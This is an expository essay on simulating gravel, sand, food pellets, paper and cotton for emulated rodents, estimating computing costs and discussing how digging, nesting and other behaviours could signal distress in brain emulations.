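A virtual habitat for a digging animal needs software that simulates how loose material moves when the animal pushes it and how the material pushes back on the animal's paws. Most robot simulators have been poor at this. *A Survey* (2025) compares several popular simulators, including Webots and Isaac Sim, and lists them as unable to simulate individual grains. Newer programs are starting to fill this gap, including Newton, a physics engine from NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), Newton simulates rigid bodies, cloth and granular material together, and one of its main components is a version of MuJoCo, the program that runs the virtual rat's body.

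Engineers can treat each grain as a separate body, treat the whole heap as one deforming substance, or record only the height of its surface. Their choice determines how much computing time the simulation needs, what the animal feels and whether it can dig a burrow.

### Every grain a separate body

The discrete element method tracks the position, speed and spin of each grain. The program lets touching grains overlap very slightly and treats each contact as a stiff, damped spring:

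push between two grains = stiffness × overlap − damping × speed at which they separate

Friction between touching grains resists sideways sliding, up to a limit proportional to the force pressing them together. The program adds up the forces on each grain, moves it a tiny distance and repeats. *Chrono DEM-Engine* (Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that also includes resistance to rolling and can join spheres together to make other shapes.

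The time steps have to be very short. Two grains pressed together rebound like a weight on a spring, faster if they are light or stiff. If the program takes too few steps during a rebound, it miscalculates the forces and the heap can fly apart. The longest safe step is proportional to √(grain mass ÷ contact stiffness).

Take the rat burrowing tube, with its 2.5 kg of gravel. Assume that the stones are identical spheres 3.5 mm across with a density of 2.65 g/cm³, about that of quartz. Each then has a mass of about 60 mg, and the tube holds about 42,000 of them. Assume also that the contact stiffness is 10,000 N/m and that a tenth of the square root is a safe step:

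step = 0.1 × √(0.00006 kg ÷ 10,000 N/m) ≈ 0.000008 seconds

The time step is 8 microseconds, within the 1 to 10 microseconds that Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues give as typical. A one-hour test needs about 460 million steps, or about 2 × 10¹³ grain updates for 42,000 stones.

At its best speed, reached with millions of spheres on two powerful graphics processors (GPUs), their program would complete these updates in about 11 hours. But small simulations don't use such chips' full capacity. In a test with a rotating drum on a single GPU, five simulated seconds took about 12 minutes with 13,024 spheres and 36 minutes with 95,180. The number of spheres in the gravel tube is between these two, so an hour of digging would probably take 6 to 18 days if the time steps were similar.

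Sand is much harder to simulate. Grains 0.5 mm across would number about 14 million, and at the same stiffness each time step would have to be about 18 times shorter. This would increase the computation roughly 6,400-fold, so simulating an hour of digging would take about eight years even at the program's best speed.

Developers can lengthen the simulation's time steps by making the grains softer, but only up to a point. A stiffness of 10,000 N/m is already low for stone. If a 300 g rat put its whole weight on one such grain, its foot would sink in by about 0.3 mm, nearly a tenth of the grain's width. Making the grain 100 times softer would allow time steps ten times as long, but the foot would have to sink 30 mm before the grain could support it, so it would go straight through.

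A realistic heap is also not enough to establish that the friction is right. In the drum test, Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues compared the slope of the simulated material with that in a real drum. For plastic and wooden balls, the slope was about right at friction settings anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.90. A developer who adjusted the friction until the gravel formed a realistic heap could therefore still make it much too slippery or too rough under a paw.

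### The heap as one substance

The material point method divides the heap into small portions and tracks each one as a point. At each step the program copies the points' mass and speed onto a grid, calculates the forces there and uses the result to move the points. The forces come from rules for how the material as a whole compresses, yields and flows. With points 2 mm apart, each would represent about 70 grains of the 0.5 mm sand.

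These simulations can be very large. In *Mixed Material Point Methods for Stiff Elastoplasticity*, Daviet (2026) used 49 million points to simulate sand pouring over a model city. Each frame took four seconds to compute on one GPU. If each frame covered a 25th of a second, the simulation ran 100 times slower than real time. The method is part of Newton and lets the sand push back on a simulated body. In one example, a walking robot adjusts its stride to the ground.

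Robotics researchers have started to train robots to dig in such worlds. *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* (2026) includes a task in which a MuJoCo robot arm shovels sand, and the arm and the sand's material points exert forces on each other. The grid cells in this task are 2 cm wide, so a rat's forepaw would fit inside one. Cells a tenth as wide would suit a rat better, but filling the same space would take 1,000 times as many.

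Smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a related method, calculates forces directly between neighbouring points, without a grid. Unjhawala, Bakke and colleagues (2025), in *A Physics-Based Continuum Model for Versatile, Scalable, and Fast Terramechanics Simulation*, used it for soil and checked it by dropping cones into 3 mm glass beads and into sand. On average, the simulated cones sank to within 3.5% of the measured depth in beads and 7.4% in sand. The researchers also simulated a NASA drum for digging lunar soil. The torque needed to turn the drum was similar to that in a grain-by-grain simulation, which suggests the method gets the overall resistance to digging about right, but they had no measurements from a real drum to compare it with.

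The newer method is much faster than simulating each grain separately, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Unjhawala and colleagues report that three seconds of a rover driving on soil took 30 seconds to compute with their method and 109 hours grain by grain. Elsewhere they cite up to seven hours for a grain-by-grain problem of about the same size, which fits better with the speeds that Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues report. At seven hours, the newer method would still be over 800 times faster.

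It would make simulating a tube of sand practical. The sand fills about 1.6 litres, which requires about 200,000 points spaced 2 mm apart. One of Unjhawala and colleagues' tests had 260,000 points and ran 12 times slower than real time, but its points were 1 cm apart. The 2 mm spacing needs time steps about five times shorter, so the sand tube might run around 50 times slower than real time. Simulating an hour of digging would then take about two days on one GPU.

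For gravel, the method would save much less, because the tube holds only 42,000 stones. It would also be less accurate. Treating a heap as a smooth substance works when the object pushing on it is much larger than the grains, and a rat's paw is only a few stones wide.

Both methods need less computing if the program stops updating material that nothing is touching. Unjhawala and colleagues update only the soil near moving bodies, and they found no significant loss of accuracy in their tests. If a habitat has to run for 22 days and each simulated hour takes 6 to 18 days of computing, simulating the gravel continuously would take 9 to 26 years. If the rat dug for half an hour a day, roughly as Makowska and Weary's rats did, simulating only the digging would take 66 to 198 days. However, gravel can slide after the rat has left, so the program should wait for the heap to settle before it stops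 updating it.

### Recording only the surface

A height map divides the ground into squares and stores the height of each. Digging lowers some squares and raises others, and a simple rule makes steep slopes slump. *Interactive Shaping of Granular Media Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a model of surface deformation to train a robot to shape sand, because simulating every particle would take too long.

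A height map stores one height for each square of ground, so it can't represent a tunnel, which has ground above it as well as below. An emulated mouse could scrape hollows in this kind of ground but couldn't dig a burrow. *SandSim* (2026) says more generally that height maps are efficient but struggle with complex changes of shape in three dimensions. A height map could crudely show a tube emptying, because the tube can be a separate solid object, but it couldn't show the stones in the air when a rat kicks them behind it.

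Height maps may not even be the fastest option. In Unjhawala and colleagues' rover test, a simpler soil model that uses a surface grid ran 18 times slower than real time, while their own method ran 11 times slower. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simpler model ran on a CPU and theirs ran on a GPU.

| Method | Forces at the paws | Burrows | Computing time for an hour at the tube |
|---|---|---|---|
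| Separate grains | Individual stones press, roll and slip | Possible, if the grains stick or lock together | Gravel: 6–18 days; sand: at least 8 years |
| One deforming substance | Smooth average pressure and drag | Possible, if the material is set to hold together | Sand: about 2 days |
| Height map | Mostly support from below, with drag added by a formula | Impossible | Short |

### What the paws would feel

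A simulation that averages the pressure on a paw could remove the pain of digging. In Oota and colleagues' simple formula for touch, a receptor signals only when the force on it exceeds a threshold. Suppose inflammation has lowered the threshold to 2 units, and gravel presses on a paw with a total force of 10 units. If two stones each press on a different receptor with 5 units, each receptor signals in proportion to the 3 units above the threshold. If the simulation instead spreads the 10 units evenly over ten receptors, each gets 1 unit and none signals.

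An emulated rat with an inflamed paw might then dig as much as a healthy one, and its developers could wrongly conclude that the injury didn't hurt. Real sand does spread pressure fairly evenly, so this problem mainly affects gravel. The paw also needs enough receptors, because a body model that outputs only one total force per paw would lose the difference between a sharp stone and soft sand, however carefully the program simulated the grains.

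Errors in the simulation could produce false sensations. *Tac2Real* (2026) discusses using the material point method to simulate the soft skin of a robot's touch sensor, and warns that the method can become unstable under strong shear or repeated contact, both of which occur in digging. In its set-up, if any particle moves too fast, the program resets every particle in that environment to a standstill. A robot in training can probably cope with an occasional reset, but an emulated animal might feel the sudden force before the reset as a blow to the paw. Developers should therefore record every reset and check whether the animal stopped digging soon afterwards.

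### Coarser gravel and food pellets

Gravel takes less computation to simulate if the stones are larger. Wodarski and colleagues let each laboratory use its own substrate, and the gravel ranged from 2–3 mm to 5–8 mm. The number of stones needed to fill the tube falls with the cube of their diameter, and larger stones allow longer time steps. If the stones averaged 6 mm, the tube would hold about 8,300, and the number of updates would fall about 11-fold.

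Burrowing tests with coarse gravel can still detect the effect of an injury. In the experiment at the drug company Asahi Kasei, which used 4–8 mm gravel, after a day rats with an inflamed paw dug out 488 g less than at baseline, while control rats dug out 256 g more. However, the drop seemed smaller with coarser material across the whole trial, so simulating coarser material might save developers computing time but weaken the signal.

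Burrowing tests for mice can use far fewer objects. In *Robustness of a multivariate composite score when evaluating distress of animal models* (Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues, 2023), one laboratory filled a 15 cm tube with 200 g of food pellets and put it in the mouse's cage two to three hours before dark. A second laboratory used 140 g in a plastic bottle. If a pellet is 10 mm across and weighs about 1 g, 200 g is only about 200 pellets.

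With the same stiffness as before, pellets this heavy allow time steps of about 32 microseconds. Simulating an hour then takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ updates, over 800 times fewer than for the rat's gravel. Building each cylindrical pellet from five spheres, as Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues did for small rods, would offset part of this reduction. But ordinary robot simulators can handle a few hundred solid objects, so a tube of pellets doesn't need software for granular material.

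Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues used pellet burrowing, nest scores, body weight and a clinical score to assess living mice with four diseases of the digestive system. In mice with pancreatic cancer, burrowing and nest scores were more consistent across variations in the experiment than body weight was. This supports the pellet test as a measure of distress, though it doesn't show that pain in particular reduced the burrowing.

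Pellets are also food, so a mouse may remove some to eat, and a sick mouse may leave them because it has no appetite. Software could separately record which pellets the mouse kicked out and which it ate. Rats don't readily dig pellets, so a rat habitat would still need gravel or sand.

### Strips, threads and cotton

A strip of crinkled paper behaves roughly like a bendable rod. A program can represent it as a chain of short segments that resist stretching, twisting and bending:

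resistance to bending = stiffness × (curvature − resting curvature)

The resting curvature makes a crinkled strip spring back into its zigzag shape. If the mouse creases the strip, the program has to change the resting curvature at that point. It must also calculate friction wherever two strips touch.

The number of segments is manageable. A mouse given 8 g of ordinary office paper (80 g per square metre), cut into strips 3 mm wide and 10 cm long, would have about 330 strips. Dividing these into 5 mm segments gives about 6,700 segments, far fewer than the number of stones in a rat's tube.

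Tangling is harder to simulate. Paper is about 0.1 mm thick, and a strip moving at half a metre per second travels its own thickness in 0.2 milliseconds. If the program checks for collisions less often than that, one strip can pass through another, and a tangle that should have held comes apart. Detecting these collisions quickly is difficult. In *GPUPhysBench*, Sun, He and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write physics programs for GPUs. The two best agents got all 50 tasks right, but collision detection was among the kinds of task where the agents' code was slowest relative to human experts' code.

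Errors in simulating the contacts between fibres matter because those contacts hold the nest together. Similarly, in a bird's nest made of loose twigs, each twig is slightly bent and presses on its neighbours, and friction stops them from sliding. Squeezing the nest makes some twigs slip into new positions, so it doesn't fully recover its shape when released. A simulation with too little friction would let the walls of a mouse's nest slump overnight, and an observer might give a healthy mouse a poor nest score.

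Surgical simulators already include flexible threads. *Simulation of Surgical Suturing Using Position-Based Dynamics and the Material Point Method* (2026) reports that, for each 4-millisecond step, the thread calculations took 0.63 milliseconds and the soft-tissue calculations about 5 milliseconds. That is fast enough for training robots, but a suture thread touches itself in only a few places, while every strip in a nest may touch many others.

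Pressed cotton is much harder to simulate than paper. A 2.5 g square contains roughly 15 km of fibre, assuming cotton of ordinary fineness, or about 600,000 fibres if each is 2.5 cm long. Developers would have to simulate tufts rather than single fibres, with the tufts joined by bonds that break when the mouse pulls hard enough. Zhang, Tagliafierro and colleagues used breakable bonds to simulate a block of granite under pressure. *Mastering Multi-State Dynamics* also includes tofu and peanut brittle that a robot can cut. But cotton fibres slide past one another and come out in wisps, so with simple bonds the square might crumble into lumps that couldn't form a nest wall.

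### Nests from pieces the mouse can carry

A full nest score on the cotton scale requires nearly all of this physics, because the mouse has to shred the cotton and build walls with it. Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues added a sixth point to the scale for a crater whose walls are higher than the curled-up mouse around more than 90% of the nest. If a simulation got tearing or friction slightly wrong, such a nest could be impossible to build, and even a healthy mouse would never reach the top score.

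The time-to-integrate-to-nest test (TINT) needs only one square of cotton that the mouse can pick up, carry and drop. A program could treat it as a small piece of cloth, which Newton can already simulate, and attach it to the mouse's jaws while they are closed. The habitat could start with a ready-made nest, so the mouse wouldn't have to build one first.

Some tests with several pieces of cotton are nearly as easy to simulate as those with one. In Negus and colleagues' test, a mouse gathers scattered pieces and doesn't have to shred them or build high walls. The evidence from painkillers is also stronger for this test than for the TINT. Developers who can simulate only pieces that a mouse can carry would therefore do better to provide several than one.

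The mouse still has to benefit from carrying the pieces, so the program should add a little insulation for each one in the nest, and the ready-made nest shouldn't already keep the mouse perfectly warm.

### Tokens that vanish

The least demanding substitute for digging is a token that disappears when the animal scratches it. It takes almost no computation, and the software can count the tokens exactly. The count would leave out most of what happens when a mouse digs, though it might look just like a burrowing score.

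Gravel is heavy and resists the paws, so digging it takes effort and can hurt. If a simulation replaces gravel with tokens that vanish at a touch, a mouse with a sore paw would have little reason to stop digging. Shepherd and colleagues' mice kept digging in light bedding despite their inflamed paws, and scratching at tokens would take even less effort.

Digging also leaves a pile behind the animal and opens a hollow in front, where a mouse may find a dark place to sit. Tokens that vanish leave no pile or shelter. An emulated gerbil might scratch at them endlessly, as living gerbils without a burrow do in bare corners. A mouse might lose interest after a few minutes, and its baseline digging would then be too low to show a drop caused by pain.

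Developers could try to make up for this by stimulating the emulated brain's reward circuits each time a token vanished. The task would then resemble pressing a lever for a reward, and a large enough reward might keep the mouse scratching even in severe pain.

A better token would take a realistic pull to loosen, roll away when kicked and leave a gap that the mouse could enter. It would then be much like a food pellet, but pellets have the advantage that living mice have already dug them. Developers could test any other simplified material by making a real version and giving it to healthy and injured mice. If the healthy mice ignored it, or the injured mice dug as much as the healthy ones, it would be of little use in the virtual habitat.

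## How the measures compare, and when a decline can be read as distress

Developers who can't simulate every object in a rodent's cage have to choose which behaviours to watch. The choice depends on what each behaviour needs from the simulation, how reliably pain reduces it in living animals, and what else could reduce it.

| Measure | Object needed | Sensation needed | Motive needed | Length of run | Evidence in living animals | Most likely false alarm |
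|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burrowing | Tube of gravel (rats) or food pellets (mice) | Pressure on the paws, light and dark | Digging itself, or a dark shelter | An hour or two, after several days of practice and baseline | Strong in rats, weak in mice | A new shelter makes the tube less attractive |
| Nest quality | Paper strips or cotton | Cold, touch at the mouth and paws | Warmth and cover | One night per score | Moderate in mice, but painkillers and anaesthetics also change nests | The habitat is warm |
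| Gathering cotton | Several light pieces | Cold, touch at the mouth | Warmth | 10 to 90 minutes | Good in mice for brief pain, weaker after surgery | The mouse is asleep |
| Wheel running | Wheel | Pressure on the paws, joint and muscle signals | Running itself | About a week to settle, then every night | Good for a few days of inflammation, conflicting for nerve injury | The paws slip, or there is more room to run elsewhere |
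| Grooming | None, or a drop of virtual oil | Touch and irritation all over the skin | Clean fur, relief from irritation | Five minutes to three days | Moderate after surgery | Skin signals don't reach the brain |
| Daily activity | Space, food and a light cycle | Light, hunger, tiredness | Food, exploration | Several days or more | Weak for lasting injuries, better for surgery and sickness | The body clock has drifted |

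All six measures can fall for reasons other than pain. In *Comparative Evaluation of Analgesics in a Murine Bile Duct Ligation Model*, Leitner, Schreiber and colleagues (2025) tied off the bile ducts of mice, which causes severe liver disease. The mice dug less, built worse nests, lost weight and grimaced more. The researchers concluded that none of these signs could distinguish pain from other kinds of distress. If a drug improved the signs, they would interpret this as better welfare, not specifically as less pain.

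This limitation matters less to the developers of an emulated mouse, who would also want to know about fear or sickness. Their bigger problem is a decline that involves no distress, such as a flat nest in a warm habitat or less digging because the simulated gravel has jammed.

The measures also differ in useful ways. Pain can increase grooming, a wheel takes little compute to simulate, and nest building depends on a working sense of cold, so one fault rarely affects every measure. If the sense of cold failed, a mouse would build a poor nest but probably run as far as before. If a forepaw malfunctioned, the mouse might dig and run less but still carry cotton in its mouth. Observers would therefore learn more from a habitat with a wheel, a tube of pellets and some cotton than from one with only three kinds of gravel to dig.

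### Seven explanations for a decline

If an emulated rodent becomes less active, its developers should consider at least seven explanations, each of which they can check:

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Faulty body or physics | Let a controller trained to imitate a healthy rodent dig in the same body and habitat. If it also moves less material than it used to, look for a fault there. |
| Missing sensation | Cool the air slightly or put a drop of water on the fur. See whether the signals reach the brain and whether the animal responds. |
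| Missing motive | Make the behaviour more worthwhile, for instance by removing a spare shelter. A motivated animal should do more of it. |
| Barren habitat | Add material to dig, a dark retreat or new objects, and see whether the behaviour returns. |
| Wrong hour | Record a whole day and compare the start of activity with the light schedule. |
| Sickness-like or sedated state | Check how much the animal eats, how quickly it reacts, and the levels of simulated drugs and hormones. |
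| Pain | Give a simulated painkiller at a dose that doesn't change a healthy copy's behaviour, and see whether the behaviour returns. |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Jammed gravel might explain why a mouse stopped digging, and it might also have hurt the mouse's paws, so developers should repeat the other checks after fixing one problem.

Developers could save an emulated mouse's complete state as soon as its behaviour changed, then pause the emulation and check the simulated body and habitat for errors. If the mouse can suffer, it presumably doesn't while its brain is paused, so the developers, unlike a vet examining a living mouse, needn't leave it in pain while they look for the cause.

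Sedation is hard to recognise from digging alone, but other signs may help. Before any surgery, Leitner and colleagues put the opioid tramadol in the drinking water of ten healthy mice. The mice dug less and built worse nests, probably because the drug sedated them, but their faces didn't look significantly more pained and their scores on a checklist of clinical signs didn't worsen. After surgery, all four measures worsened. A mouse that digs and nests less but has a normal face may therefore be sedated, although ten mice are too few to rule out a small change in their faces. An emulation would need realistic facial muscles for this comparison to work.

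An emulated mouse could be drowsy without any drug if its developers set its simulated brain chemistry wrongly. They would then have no drug level to check, so they would have to look for unusual activity in the circuits that control wakefulness.

### What a decline does to the odds

The checks matter because they reduce false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers run 1,000 emulated mice and 200 of them are in distress. Before anyone looks at its behaviour, each mouse has a 0.2 probability of being in distress. Distress makes 80% of those 200 mice dig less, which gives 160 true alarms.

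In a poor habitat, 60% of the 800 mice that aren't in distress also dig less, which adds 480 false alarms. Only a quarter of the mice that dig less are therefore in distress:

probability of distress after a decline = 160 ÷ (160 + 480) = 0.25

Now suppose the developers have checked the habitat and fixed its faults, so that only 10% of the mice without distress dig less. There are now 80 false alarms:

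probability of distress after a decline = 160 ÷ (160 + 80) ≈ 0.67

Distress affects digging equally in both cases. The decline is better evidence in the checked habitat only because fewer other things cause it.

Nobody knows what the starting probability should be for a real emulation. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.2, a decline in the checked habitat would raise it only to about 0.30. The example also assumes that a poor habitat reduces digging without distressing the mouse. If the habitat does distress the mouse, some of the declines counted as false alarms reflect real distress.

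Even a probability of 0.25 could justify helping the animal. Live Science quotes Sandberg as recommending a "better safe than sorry" strategy, because people probably won't agree on whether software can suffer. A simulated painkiller or a better shelter takes little effort to provide, so developers could provide either before they were sure. They would need stronger evidence to conclude that a particular part of the emulation causes pain.

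A decline in a second behaviour can provide some of that evidence. In the checked habitat, a decline in digging is eight times as likely in a distressed mouse as in one without distress (80% against 10%). If wheel running were equally informative and its false alarms had causes unrelated to those for digging, declines in both would raise the probability of distress from 0.2 to about 0.94. If the same faulty paw could reduce both behaviours, the second decline would add much less.

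### Combining several measures

Different measures can detect distress at different times, so relying on only one can miss some of it. Tang, Nierath and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing animal well-being between bile duct ligation models*, blocked either the whole bile duct or only the branch from one lobe of the liver. In mice with the whole duct blocked, a clinical distress score was significantly worse than before surgery in the early, middle and late phases, but burrowing was significantly lower only in the late phase. In mice with one branch blocked, burrowing fell in the early phase, while the clinical score was significantly worse only in the middle phase.

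The results for the whole-duct group probably understate the distress, because the researchers had to kill five of the 14 mice and the behavioural results cover only the nine survivors.

In their 2023 study of mice with digestive diseases, Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues show how measures can be combined. Their method, Relative Severity Assessment (RELSA), combines body weight, burrowing and a clinical distress score into one number. It compares each change from an animal's baseline with the largest change in a reference group, in this case mice that had surgery to implant a transmitter in the abdomen. It then combines the results, giving large changes more weight than small ones, which are more likely to be noise. A score of 1 means that an animal is about as badly affected as the reference mice were at their worst.

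A simplified version of such a score is:

score = √(average of the squared ratios), where each ratio = change in the animal ÷ largest change in the reference group

In an invented example, a mouse digs 60% less than at baseline, and the largest fall in the reference group was 80%, so the ratio is 0.75. The mouse has lost 2% of its weight, compared with 10% in the reference group, for a ratio of 0.2. Its clinical score hasn't changed, so that ratio is zero. The combined score is about 0.45, whereas a plain average would be 0.32.

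Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues took each mouse's highest score during the experiment and compared four diseases. They then repeated the analysis with a reference group from another laboratory, using only body weight and burrowing:

| Condition | Typical highest score, first reference group | Typical highest score, second reference group | Survival reported in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical liver damage | 0.40 | 0.31 | 100% |
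| Pancreatic cancer | 0.61 | 0.58 | 83% |
| Chronic pancreatitis | 0.70 | 0.65 | 99% |
| Blocked bile duct | 1.10 | 0.89 | 64–70% |

The method ranked the conditions in the same order with both reference groups, even though the laboratories used different sexes and housing, which is good evidence that it can rank conditions by severity. It is less good at setting a fixed limit, because a blocked bile duct scored above 1 with one reference group and below 1 with the other. A score below 1 shouldn't reassure developers, because a disease that kills about a third of mice can score 0.89.

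The highest score also ignores how long distress lasts. Talbot, Kumstel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to weigh brief severe distress against longer moderate distress. For an emulated mouse, developers would at least need to measure duration in simulated time, because running the emulation slowly doesn't make an hour of pain longer for the mouse.

A composite score for an emulated mouse could include wheel running and cotton gathering. Body weight would be useful only if the emulation simulated eating and metabolism. Developers would need to take some of the same measurements from the living reference mice. They should also keep the result for each measure, because no one can tell from the composite score alone which behaviour changed. Grooming would be awkward to include, since either a rise or a fall could be a sign of pain.

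### Animals that never dug

A score based on percentages of baseline also fails if the baseline is zero. Because of this floor effect, developers could miss distress altogether.

In the invented example with the checked habitat, 40 of the 200 distressed mice and 720 of the 800 others keep digging. If a mouse keeps digging, the probability that it is in distress falls from 0.2 to about 0.05. But if none of the mice ever dug, the developers learn nothing from the absence of a decline, and the probability remains 0.2.

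A low baseline causes much the same problem as a zero baseline. The useful quantity is how large the expected fall is compared with ordinary variation from day to day:

visibility of a decline = baseline × expected proportional fall ÷ day-to-day standard deviation

Suppose a mouse normally moves 150 g of pellets a day, with a standard deviation of 20 g, and pain reduces this by a third. The fall is 50 g, or 2.5 standard deviations, which observers could probably notice in a day. If the mouse normally moves only 30 g with the same variation, the fall is 10 g, or half a standard deviation. Even if observers knew the baseline exactly, they would need to average about 16 days of digging for the fall to be twice the standard deviation of that average. The fifth of rats that dug poorly in the eight-laboratory burrowing trial would pose this problem.

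Ordinary cages can produce a floor effect in living animals too. Jirkof and colleagues report that researchers rarely see adult mice play in standard, shoebox-sized cages, although they often play in spacious ones. A lack of play in a small cage therefore wouldn't show whether the mice were distressed or content.

An emulated mouse might also be in distress from the moment its developers switched it on. Its baseline behaviour would then already be low and might never decline further. Developers could detect this only by comparing the emulation with healthy living mice.

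Normal burrowing doesn't prove that an animal is happy either. Jirkof and colleagues point out that most laboratory rats and mice already burrow a lot in standard conditions, so it is unclear whether a burrowing test could distinguish a neutral state from a good one. Calls are a more promising sign in rats, which call at around 50 kHz, too high for people to hear, during play and other pleasant experiences, and at about 22 kHz during unpleasant ones. Researchers haven't found an equally clear distinction in mouse calls.

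### How rich the habitat should be

Researchers could try to prevent a floor effect either by reproducing a living rodent's surroundings as closely as possible or by simulating only the cues and consequences that each behaviour depends on.

The main argument for close reproduction is that nobody knows in advance which details matter. Gerbils given a chamber without an entrance tube still developed compulsive digging, which a complete artificial burrow prevented. Few people designing a virtual burrow would have guessed that the tube was so important. Zanichelli and colleagues report that experts also disagree about whether a faithful emulation needs the whole body or only the brain, and think that only experiments can determine which details are essential.

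Reproducing the cage closely would also make comparisons fairer. If an emulated mouse digs less than a living one in an identical cage, the cage can't be the reason. A rich habitat also reduces the risk of boredom, which could distress an animal however well the tests worked.

Those who would simulate only the necessary cues can reply that a habitat affects the brain only through the senses. If two kinds of simulated gravel produce the same signals from the skin, muscles, eyes and ears, the emulated brain can't distinguish them, however differently they are calculated. Finer detail uses computing power and adds more things that can go wrong. A fault in a tangled paper nest could trap a paw, whereas a few simple pieces of cotton would keep the mouse warm and be easier to check.

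Living animals provide some support for this approach. Rats dig more than a kilogram of gravel in nearly bare test cages, and mice run on wheels even though nothing in their natural habitat resembles one. A habitat can therefore look quite unnatural and still allow a useful test.

The disagreement depends mostly on how well researchers understand each behaviour. Warmth is a well-established motive for nest building, so a simplified nest that provides insulation is a reasonable substitute. Researchers are much less sure how much of a mouse's motivation to dig comes from the digging, the material or the shelter, so simplifying gravel is riskier.

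Developers could test a simplified habitat by running the same emulated mouse for a few hours in a detailed version and then in the simplified one. If its behaviour and the signals reaching its brain were similar in both, they could use the simplified version for longer runs. A match over a few hours wouldn't rule out boredom after several weeks, so they should still provide more variety than the tests require. The detailed version also shouldn't copy a bare laboratory cage, which can itself distress a mouse.

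### Testing an emulation without hurting it

Before relying on any of these measures, developers could test the emulation in stages, starting with tests that need no injury:

1. Compare its digging, nests, running and daily rhythm with those of healthy living animals.
2. Make harmless changes to the habitat and see whether it responds as living animals do.
3. Give it simulated drugs while it is healthy and check whether they have the expected side effects.
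4. If an unexplained decline occurs, work through the seven explanations and try a simulated painkiller.

The comparison with healthy animals resembles the "embodied Turing test" that Zador and colleagues proposed. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a virtual animal passes this test if observers can't distinguish it from its living counterpart in a virtual environment. For distress monitoring, the comparison should include how much behaviour varies from day to day, because an emulated animal could match the average and still be unrealistically steady or erratic.

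The best comparison would be with the animal whose brain the developers copied. Healthy rats in the eight-laboratory trial dug out anywhere from nothing to nearly the whole tube, so almost any amount of digging would fall within the normal range for the species. The animal's own record gives a much stricter test, but researchers would have to collect it before mapping the brain's wiring, because mapping destroys the brain. Recording several weeks of digging, nesting and running in a cage that the developers could later simulate would be enough to be useful.

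Even an excellent match wouldn't prove that the emulation worked for the right reasons. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated fly that walked realistically with a worm's wiring, and they call its walking biologically meaningless.

Harmless changes are a stronger test because they show whether the same causes affect the emulation and the living animal. Developers could warm the habitat, which should lead to flatter nests, or replace a dark burrowing tube with a transparent one, which should reduce digging. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise want emulations to be tested on embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances, as well as on how well they predict brain activity.

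Drug side effects could show, without hurting the animal, that a behaviour is able to decline. An emulated mouse's responses could be compared with those of Leitner and colleagues' healthy mice, in which tramadol reduced digging and nest building, metamizole (a non-opioid painkiller) reduced body weight and was followed by low water intake, and carprofen had no significant effect on any of these. If simulated tramadol reduced the emulated mouse's digging but simulated carprofen did not, the developers would know that digging had not already been at its minimum and that the emulation responded differently to the two drugs, but not whether pain reduced its digging.

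### The missing positive control

To find that out directly, the developers would need a positive control, a test under conditions that should produce the effect. For an emulated rat, that could mean inflaming a simulated paw and causing the suffering the developers want to prevent. By Sandberg's principle of analogy, they would need the same kind of justification for this as for hurting a living rat.

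Pain researchers already face a version of this problem. Leitner and colleagues did not get permission to operate on a group of mice without giving them painkillers, so they could compare three drugs with one another but not measure how much pain any of them relieved. They write that high ethical standards can reduce what researchers learn and create new ethical dilemmas.

A brief painful test on one animal might prevent far more suffering than it caused, because an unreliable measure could leave thousands of later emulations in pain without anyone noticing. But the harm would be fairly likely if the emulation could suffer at all, while the benefit would depend on whether the result applied to other emulations. Restoring the animal to an earlier saved state would remove its memory of the pain, but the pain would still have happened.

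Developers could start by emulating only the early part of the pain pathway, feeding it signals recorded from inflamed paws in living animals, and comparing its output with recordings from the same part of a living nervous system. An isolated circuit seems less likely to suffer than a whole brain, although nobody can be sure that it wouldn't. This test would show whether damage signals reached the brain in a realistic form, but not whether they made the animal less willing to dig.

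If a software fault gave an emulated mouse a sore paw, its developers would have a reason to give it a painkiller at once, and they could record whether its digging recovered. Because they would know the exact dose that reached each receptor, the result would be easier to interpret than that of Leitner and colleagues' experiment, where seven of nine mice drank too little metamizole after the first operation to get an effective dose.

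A painful test should be a last resort, used only after the emulation has passed the harmless tests. It would make sense to use one copy and the weakest stimulus expected to change its behaviour, and to stop as soon as the behaviour changed. Without such a test, developers could still treat a decline as a warning, but they couldn't rely on normal behaviour to rule out pain.

### Many copies of one animal

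Running more copies of one scanned brain would do little to strengthen the results, because the copies aren't independent animals. Testing 20 copies of one mouse can't show how mice in general respond, just as weighing one mouse 20 times can't show how much mice in general weigh.

In the extreme case, the copies would be identical throughout. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers emulated people in identical worlds, where the same prepared list of random numbers determines any random events. Every copy then sees the same outcomes. If developers ran 20 emulated mice this way, they would get the same amount of digging 20 times. The 20 results would contain no more information than one, even though their standard deviation of zero would make them look very precise.

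Copies with different random events would behave somewhat differently, but they would still share the original's strengths, habits and oddities. Statisticians estimate how many independent animals a group of related results is worth with this formula:

effective number = copies ÷ (1 + (copies − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. If ρ were 0.6, an invented figure, 20 copies would be equivalent to 20 ÷ 12.4, or about 1.6, independent mice. However many copies the developers ran, they could never be equivalent to more than 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7, independent mice.

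If developers scanned one of the mice that hardly run even when healthy, a thousand copies of it might all ignore the wheel, and the developers could wrongly conclude that emulated mice don't run. They would need scans of several mice, preferably of both sexes and more than one strain, to find out how common the behaviour was.

Copies are very useful, however, for finding faults quickly. Developers can change one thing in one copy, such as the friction of the gravel, and leave the other unchanged. Any difference between them must then come from the change or, if the random events differ, from chance. Comparisons between living animals are never this clean. But the result of a comparison between copies would apply only to that mouse, so repeating a painful test on more of its copies could cause more suffering while teaching developers almost nothing about other mice.
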